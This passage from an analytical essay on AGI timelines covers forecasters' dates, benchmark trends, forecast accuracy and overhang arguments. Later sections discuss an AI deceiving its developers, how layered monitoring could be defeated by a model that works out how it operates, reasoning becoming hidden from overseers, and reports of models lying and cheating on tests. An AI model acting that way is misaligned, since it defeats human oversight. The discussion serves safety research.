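If she moves 20 points of weight from the first case to the third, the total falls to 32.5%, but if she moves them to the second case, it falls only to 38.5%. So doubting that current methods suffice lowers the total only modestly, unless she also thinks many ideas are missing.

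A well-known survey of 475 researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), doesn't separate these two kinds of doubt. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Someone who gave that answer might think that one idea is missing, or twenty. If our forecaster uses the other 24% as her weight for the first case and splits the rest between the other two in the same proportion as before, her total is still about 38%. The survey also predates ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

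The same arithmetic explains why many forecasts have a long tail. If human-level fluid intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the weight on "current methods suffice" should fall from 40% to about 22%, and that on "many ideas are missing" should rise from 25% to about 41%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect it soon and still expect a long wait if it doesn't come by then.

### Five forecasts

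Demis Hassabis, one of the forecasters in the table, heads Google DeepMind and has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project, also in the table, is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast | Assumed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Human-level fluid intelligence | Median of about eight years | Mostly today's methods, with AI doing much of the research |
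| Chollet | September 2026 | AI that learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Earlier than his previous date, the early 2030s | New methods added to deep learning |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | Scaling, plus perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI that automates AI research |
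| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AI that transforms the world by working out how to work things out | 3% to 10% within 10 to 15 years, median about 2075 | Probably several deep ideas still to find |

The events that Greenblatt and Chollet forecast come closest to human-level fluid intelligence. The AI Futures Project forecasts performance, which a system might reach partly through enormous knowledge. Benson-Tilsen puts little weight on his own numbers. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he worries that publishing probabilities encourages people to copy each other's beliefs and hides the reasoning behind them.

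### Greenblatt's dates and the evidence since

In spring 2026, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research in five and a half to six years, with a 25% chance within two and a half. His forecast of eight years for human-level fluid intelligence covers any method, though most of the probability comes from methods like today's. He expected today's methods to reach the level of top human experts in about nine years.

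He warns against estimating the second date by adding a typical delay to the first. Suppose automation takes 2, 6 or 14 years, and human-level fluid intelligence follows 0, 1 or 8 years later, with each possibility equally likely. The two medians add up to 7 years, but the median total wait is 10 years, because a long delay in either stage makes the total long.

That spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had already raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. Progress since then has been faster than he expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt thought AI would speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the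 historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

In an article listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt also says he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos, an Anthropic model, had really made the company's employees four times as productive. In his model of research, where progress grows with labour^0.55, a 1.7-fold speed-up would take about 2.6 times as much labour. That is well short of four, but still enough to make the dates he forecast in spring look too late.

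The METR estimate also raises a problem for Benson-Tilsen. He expected automation to speed up research by perhaps 1.5 to 2 times, and Anthropic seems to have reached that range while people still did much of the work. He can reply that METR measured progress on benchmarks, and that progress towards the missing ideas may be no faster than before.

### Chollet's revisions

In 2024, Chollet argued that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. A year later, he cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that he thought researchers had made big progress on what he saw as the main obstacles. In March 2026 he forecast AGI for the early 2030s, nearly the same date as his 2025 estimate.

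When ARC-AGI-3 was released, he said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, he called progress "twice as fast" as he had predicted and moved his forecast earlier, as Pixel Magazine reports in *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Taken literally, that pace would cut a six-year wait to three. But ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what he means by AGI, and progress on the rest may not be as fast.

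Chollet has shortened his dates but still doesn't believe that scale alone is enough. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he repeats his objection that making models larger barely raised their scores on his puzzles. He thinks new methods were necessary, and he has been surprised by how soon they worked. In the example above, he would raise the chance of arrival in the second case, whereas a believer in scaling would consider the first case more likely than before.

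### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating first coding and then AI research during 2027. By the end of 2025, AI progress was slower than in the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo's new date as "around 2030" and reports that the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In October 2026, Voss presented the 2034 date as a forecast of AGI, although it was for superintelligence and Kokotajlo had since moved his dates earlier.

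AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later introduced a simple way to estimate this date from how much AI already speeds up coding. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

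months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months, a needed speed-up of 20 and a present speed-up of 2. The ratio is (20 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table keeps his doubling time and needed speed-up but varies the present speed-up, using figures that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discusses.

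| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overstate it. This one input therefore adds about two and a half years of uncertainty to any forecast that uses this method, even before considering whether ideas are missing.

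METR's November report then moved the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, counting only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They have possible explanations for the error but no firm conclusion, so the new dates should carry wide margins of error.

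Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people were only taking into account evidence they should have used months earlier.

The project's simple extrapolations assume that whatever AI still lacks, including any missing idea, will arrive at the pace of the trend. One input, "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, bears more directly on this issue. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks designed to measure it. But those tasks have checkable answers, and choosing well among known kinds of experiment may need much less fluid intelligence than thinking of a new kind.

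### What task length measures

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt assumed that the horizon doubles every 170 days and found that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. Four years contain 8.6 doublings, enough to lengthen the horizon from 26 minutes to a working month of 167 hours.

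Such a calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours, at 50% reliability, by the end of 2026. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A line through those two models implies a doubling every two months, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

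It is also unclear what horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and note that people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. Greenblatt expected AI to reach horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If a system can do a year of that work but only a few hours of messier work, its horizon reflects its training more than its ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

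A model can handle long tasks and still do poorly on tests of fluid intelligence. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon but, like other leading models, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses simple, unfamiliar games. The harness accounts for some of that low score, but a forecaster who treated task length as a measure of fluid intelligence would still have expected a much higher one.

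Results inside companies are lower too. METR's horizon at 80% reliability reached three hours in April, but in October OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. The internal figures may understate the agents' progress, because researchers probably give them harder and vaguer tasks as they improve.

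Extrapolation roughly worked for ARC-AGI-3. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Alberto said that extending the trend would put the test near a full score by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September, though only with the Provider Adapter. So trends can predict progress on short unfamiliar problems once a test exists and models have begun to improve on it. For learning over months, there are hardly any scores to extrapolate from.

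### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

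| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
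| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few such steps from doing well.

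Older forecasts leaned the same way. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters saw a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Some forecasts have been accurate, however. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But the forecasters in Epoch's study were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and Todd's revenue forecast for 2026, $225 billion, now looks too high.

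None of this shows whether the progress came from new algorithms or from scale, so sceptics of scaling can accept all of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, does so in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He regards the symbolic notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote during games as vindication, but still expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

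But this defence doesn't support late dates. If symbolic world models were the missing ingredient, developers supplied them within a few months of ARC-AGI-3's release, apparently through training and without a separate symbolic system. Sceptics who expect a long wait therefore need a reason to think the remaining ingredients are harder to find. Long-run learning is the best candidate for such an ingredient, because attempts to build it have so far produced only small or narrow gains.

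The largest errors in Todd's comparison concern mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Those errors are a good reason to expect fast progress on other skills that can be trained this way, but a weaker reason to expect it on skills that take months to learn and test. In the example at the start of this section, the forecaster might therefore raise the chance under "one or two ideas are missing" from 40% to 60%, which adds seven points to her total. She would have much less reason to raise the 10% under "many ideas are missing", and doubling it would add only 2.5 points.

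## How the answer changes forecasts of the pace and safety of AI

Forecasters who agree on when AI will reach human-level fluid intelligence can still disagree about how it will progress until then. If models become skilled mainly by training on relevant data, AI will improve quickly in some fields and barely at all in others. If fluid intelligence emerges with scale, AI will improve in most fields together. If fluid intelligence requires a new algorithm, AI may improve little for years and then a great deal at once. How much warning people get about dangerous abilities also depends on which of these happens.

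### Uneven progress if skill comes from relevant data

The 2026 post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* proposes a "hungry for domain data" hypothesis. It holds that developers are running out of human-written training material, so further progress will need synthetic data or much more data from particular fields. On this view, only some fields can easily supply such data, and models won't generalize well enough to make up for what is missing in the others. The table groups the post's examples by where the data would come from.

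| Source of data | Fields | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or automatic checking | Games, programming, mathematics, perhaps robotics | Fast progress |
| Products in daily use | Conversation, practical coding, later business operations | Progress as customers adopt them |
| Large existing records | Protein structure, genomics, finance | Progress once someone has processed the records |
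| New physical experiments | Medicine, biology of living organisms | Slow and expensive progress |

Progress in robotics is hard to predict. A computer can simulate a falling cup quite accurately, but not the full variety of homes, lighting and materials that a household robot would meet.

On this hypothesis, AI might complete month-long software tasks and still be more like a very good team of assistants than a senior researcher. It might speed up AI research tenfold, but only after years of hard work. The post's author gives about a 20% chance that a shortage of relevant data will seriously slow AI progress compared with the AI Futures Project's median forecast. Uneven progress is more likely than such a slowdown, because progress can be uneven without being slow.

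Some evidence fits the hypothesis. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the progress forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data, though it relies on its author's experience rather than detailed measurements. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers can check answers automatically in both fields, so automatic checking doesn't guarantee equal progress.

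Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. The post itself points out that models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training data probably hasn't changed much. AI could also get around the data shortage by writing better simulations, or by working out a field's principles from existing data. Both would require some fluid intelligence, so the hypothesis is most plausible if fluid intelligence improves slowly.

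### Broad progress if fluid intelligence emerges with scale

If larger training runs steadily improve fluid intelligence itself, each new model should do better in many fields, including some that its developers never trained it for. People could then measure the improvement and prepare for the next model.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities won't jump far when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. The plan can accommodate sudden improvements only if they are not too large, not too frequent and confined to a narrow skill. For example, a model might suddenly excel at finding software flaws but still be unable to plan a whole attack.

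Their evidence is fairly good for broad measures. Researchers who extrapolated over a tenfold increase in training compute could predict average scores on large benchmarks to within 20 percentage points, though that is a wide margin if the ability is dangerous. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%, and the two they describe each followed an increase in compute of about tenfold or more.

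Chance makes individual abilities harder to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* argues that the probability that a training run acquires a skill may change smoothly with scale. Suppose the probability is 10% for a small model, 30% for a medium one and 60% for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size will see the skill appear suddenly or not at all, and a rival with identical plans may see it appear at a different size.

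Continuous progress can also be fast. In Filan's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Albanie, who worked on the plan's assumptions, explains that these assumptions concern inputs such as computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI does more of the research, that effort could grow very fast, and years of gradual progress could happen in months.

Whether such progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that twice as many researchers do the same work in half the time. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the fifth takes less than four months with a return of 1.2 and nearly eleven with a return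 of 0.83.

The second figure, which Shah and colleagues cite, is an estimate for computer chess with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for other kinds of software mostly exceed 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic, and the growth in the number of chips, which makes it too pessimistic.

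*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a view in which hardware, data or missing theoretical insights hold progress back even after AI has automated research. On this view, AI might take another decade or more to far surpass people in nearly every field.

### How a missing algorithm could cause a jump

An "overhang" is a stock of computing power that today's methods cannot use to full effect but a better one could. The argument for a jump goes as follows:

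1. Companies build enormous data centres for language models. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips equal to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.
2. Language models still lack an efficient way to learn unfamiliar skills, so all this hardware achieves less than it could.
3. Someone finds an algorithm that supplies what is missing.
4. The algorithm runs on the existing chips, and the new system can also learn from existing texts, tools and training environments.
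5. AI improves within months by as much as it would otherwise have improved over years of construction.

Suppose the new method needs 10^24 operations to train a system with human-level fluid intelligence. If researchers discover it when the largest affordable run is 10^22 operations, they will have to build weaker systems first, and everyone can watch these improve. If they discover it when companies can afford 10^26, the first full-sized run could use 100 times as many operations as human-level fluid intelligence requires.

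A long search for the algorithm would therefore make the jump larger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly argues that, because the stock of chips keeps growing, a company that pauses will reach each later level of ability with more computing power than if it had not paused.

Byrnes, who believes that human intelligence rests on an undiscovered core algorithm, expects an even sharper jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

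His reason is that language models get much of their ability by imitating people, which makes them useful early but leaves them near the level of what they imitate. A system that learned by itself would be useless for a long time, but by the time it reached human understanding, it would already have what it needed to go further with more training.

### Why a new method might start weak

Greenblatt disagrees in a reply to *Foom and Doom 1*. He expects the first version of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the computation a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Developers would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models, so its benefits would add to the existing trend in AI progress. He expects a system trained on a far larger machine to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming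 card.

Even AlphaZero didn't cross the human range all at once. Greenblatt estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to play far above the best human as to reach a skilled player's level, and Go programs as a whole took many years to make the same progress.

Another participant argues that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful, and partial copies should be useful too. A third objects that a copy of a finished steam engine, built piece by piece, may not move until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, but he doubts that anyone will be impressed until the new method can do something language models can't, and he expects it to be nearly complete by then.

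The reasoning models of 2024 offer a partial test, because they combined a new training method with a lot of existing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its broad index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when these models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The new method sped up progress but did not produce a sudden leap.

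On ARC-AGI-1, however, the best general-purpose models rose from 5% to 75.7% within a year. A broad index measures both knowledge and reasoning, so it can rise smoothly even when fluid intelligence jumps. Anyone watching for an overhang should therefore track scores on tests of unfamiliar problems separately.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but possible. It adds that a breakthrough might take years to yield results, because engineers have to adapt it to their hardware and some methods show their full benefit only in large training runs. The need for large runs also supports the overhang argument, since a method that looks mediocre in small experiments could work unexpectedly well the first time a company tries it at full scale.

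A jump that takes several months to a few years seems more likely than one within a single training run. Byrnes's faster version requires the new method to stay useless until it is almost finished, and his evidence for this is mostly an analogy with the brain. Greenblatt also expects rapid change, over six months to a few years, though he gives some chance that it takes about a decade.

### Why weak fluid intelligence makes deception harder

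An AI that wanted to deceive its developers over a long period would have to work out what they can observe, keep its story consistent, tell real opportunities from tests, and adapt when the developers changed their defences. These are unfamiliar problems, because developers don't publish every detail of their monitoring. A model with vast knowledge but little fluid intelligence would mostly rely on tricks it had read about, which its developers can also read about.

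*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* concludes that several layers of protection, such as regular tests, specialised AI overseers and secure computer systems, could work well against such a model. If three layers each missed 30% of attempts independently, only 2.7% of attempts would get past all three. But a model that could work out how the layers operate might find one approach that defeats them all, and the calculation would no longer apply.

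Developers can also read a model's written reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by two leaders of Google DeepMind's safety team, argues that this reasoning is informative on hard tasks, because a model can't complete them without writing its steps down (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Planning a complicated deception would be such a task. But a new design might reason internally, without words. The team is preparing for this and expects to rely next on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a system as if it were hostile.

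A model with weak fluid intelligence can still be dishonest in simple ways. It can learn to cheat on programming tests by practising on badly designed ones, and in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes cites reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

Part of this protection may already be gone. In 2025, Shah and colleagues postponed work on "goal drift", the risk that a model's goals change as it learns during use, partly because models were still poor at learning new things in context. The researchers named ARC-AGI as a test of this skill and advised developers to keep monitoring the skill to notice when goal drift became more plausible. Leading models now score above 95% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, at least in harnesses that preserve their reasoning. Poor performance on the test is therefore no longer a reason to consider goal drift less urgent, though models' weak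 learning over months still is.

The rest could disappear quickly if someone found an algorithm for long-run learning. Developers would also learn less from tests before release, because a system that failed a dangerous task in testing might learn to do it within days.

### Whether alignment methods would carry over

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and much of it consists of experiments on language models. Shah and colleagues write that if a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. But they define the current paradigm broadly. Albanie told Filan that AI without the transformer would still fit their assumption that the current paradigm continues, but AI built from uploaded human brains wouldn't.

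A system that keeps learning while in use would still count as part of the current paradigm, but it could make some safety methods fail, because each method depends on a different feature of today's models.

| Method | What it relies on | If the design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of good behaviour | The model imitates human text | May produce only an appearance of good behaviour |
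| Reading a model's reasoning | The model reasons in words | Fails if reasoning becomes internal |
| Testing before release | Abilities stay the same afterwards | Developers must repeat the tests during use |
| Limiting access and monitoring actions | People control what the system can reach | Carries over best, but may fail against a much more capable system |

Byrnes is most worried about the first row. He argues that language models seem kind because pretraining turns descriptions of human behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. But a brain-like AI could learn all about kindness without becoming kind, just as a person can learn how skateboarding works by watching, without wanting to try it. Its wishes would come from its reward function, the rule that scores its actions, and nobody knows how to write one that would make it care about people. He expects that an AI without such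 a rule would be ruthless and would hide this for as long as hiding was useful.

The Google DeepMind team is more hopeful, but about a nearer stage of AI development. Shah and Farquhar think today's models are probably similar enough to the first models that will substantially accelerate AI research that progress on alignment has a good chance of carrying over. Those models could then help align their successors. This plan could still work if the design changes, provided that language models find the new algorithm and their developers wait to use it until the models have had time to study it. It would work much less well if a small group found the algorithm first.

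The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, considers catastrophic misalignment unlikely, but in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin he also discussed why success with current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. Byrnes doesn't think current language models are secretly ruthless. He expects the risk to grow as developers rely less on human text and more on rewards for success, so part of his argument applies even if nobody finds a new algorithm.

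One commenter on the post about crystallized intelligence fears that a slowdown would make the outcome worse. Companies would have a strong incentive to try other designs, and safety researchers would be experts on the wrong kind of system when one of those designs succeeded. A slowdown would give those researchers more time, but they would have to spend some of it on methods that don't depend on language models.

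### Harms that do not depend on fluid intelligence

Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, often requires only known methods. A fraudster doesn't need a new kind of fraud if an AI can hold a million convincing conversations at once. Many computer systems have well-known flaws that their owners haven't fixed, and a model with practised skill could search for them continuously. Greater fluid intelligence would add new methods of attack, but known methods are dangerous at that scale even without it.

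Concentration of power doesn't depend on human-level fluid intelligence either. Until now, a government that wanted to watch all its citizens needed many officials to read messages and write reports, and some of them might refuse or tell the press. Most of that work is routine, so an AI system could do it without human-level fluid intelligence, and a few people could control every copy. Similarly, a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would no longer have to consider their objections.

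Shah and colleagues note that even automating existing human abilities, at much greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people achieve. Their plan covers misuse but leaves out most "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. Such institutions take years to build, so evidence that AI still learns slowly does not justify delaying work on them.

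### Who would lead

If progress depends on relevant data, different companies could lead in different fields. A company with millions of business customers might lead in office work, and one with its own laboratories might lead in drug design. Access to hospital records or factory robots could matter as much as building another data centre.

If progress depends mainly on scale, the companies with the most computing power should lead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Among weaker models, developers' own techniques and shared advances in algorithms mattered more. This is consistent with evidence that algorithms have driven much of AI's progress over time, because good ideas, unlike chips, soon spread between companies.

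A large advantage in computing power may give only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about eight to twelve months. At an older estimate of threefold a year, it would take almost two and a half years. If AI were rapidly speeding up its own development, though, even an eight-month lead could be decisive.

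If a new algorithm is necessary, who leads in AI depends on how much hardware the algorithm needs. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. Governments that monitor large data centres would then miss most of these groups. A thief would need to steal only a description of the method, which could be short enough to memorise.

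If Greenblatt is right that early versions will need huge clusters, the discoverers will have to work with a company that owns one, or see such a company copy their idea. Past innovations mostly favour his view, since the largest efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from methods that help more at larger scale. But those methods improved systems that already relied on large amounts of data and computing power, and Byrnes expects his brain-like system to rely on neither.

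The size of the lead also affects safety, because a developer that is ahead can use the time to test its system. Byrnes thinks a group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could slow down to do this, but would realistically gain only months. If several groups were close behind, each developer would have reason to skip the tests, whether it had advanced through computing power or a new algorithm.
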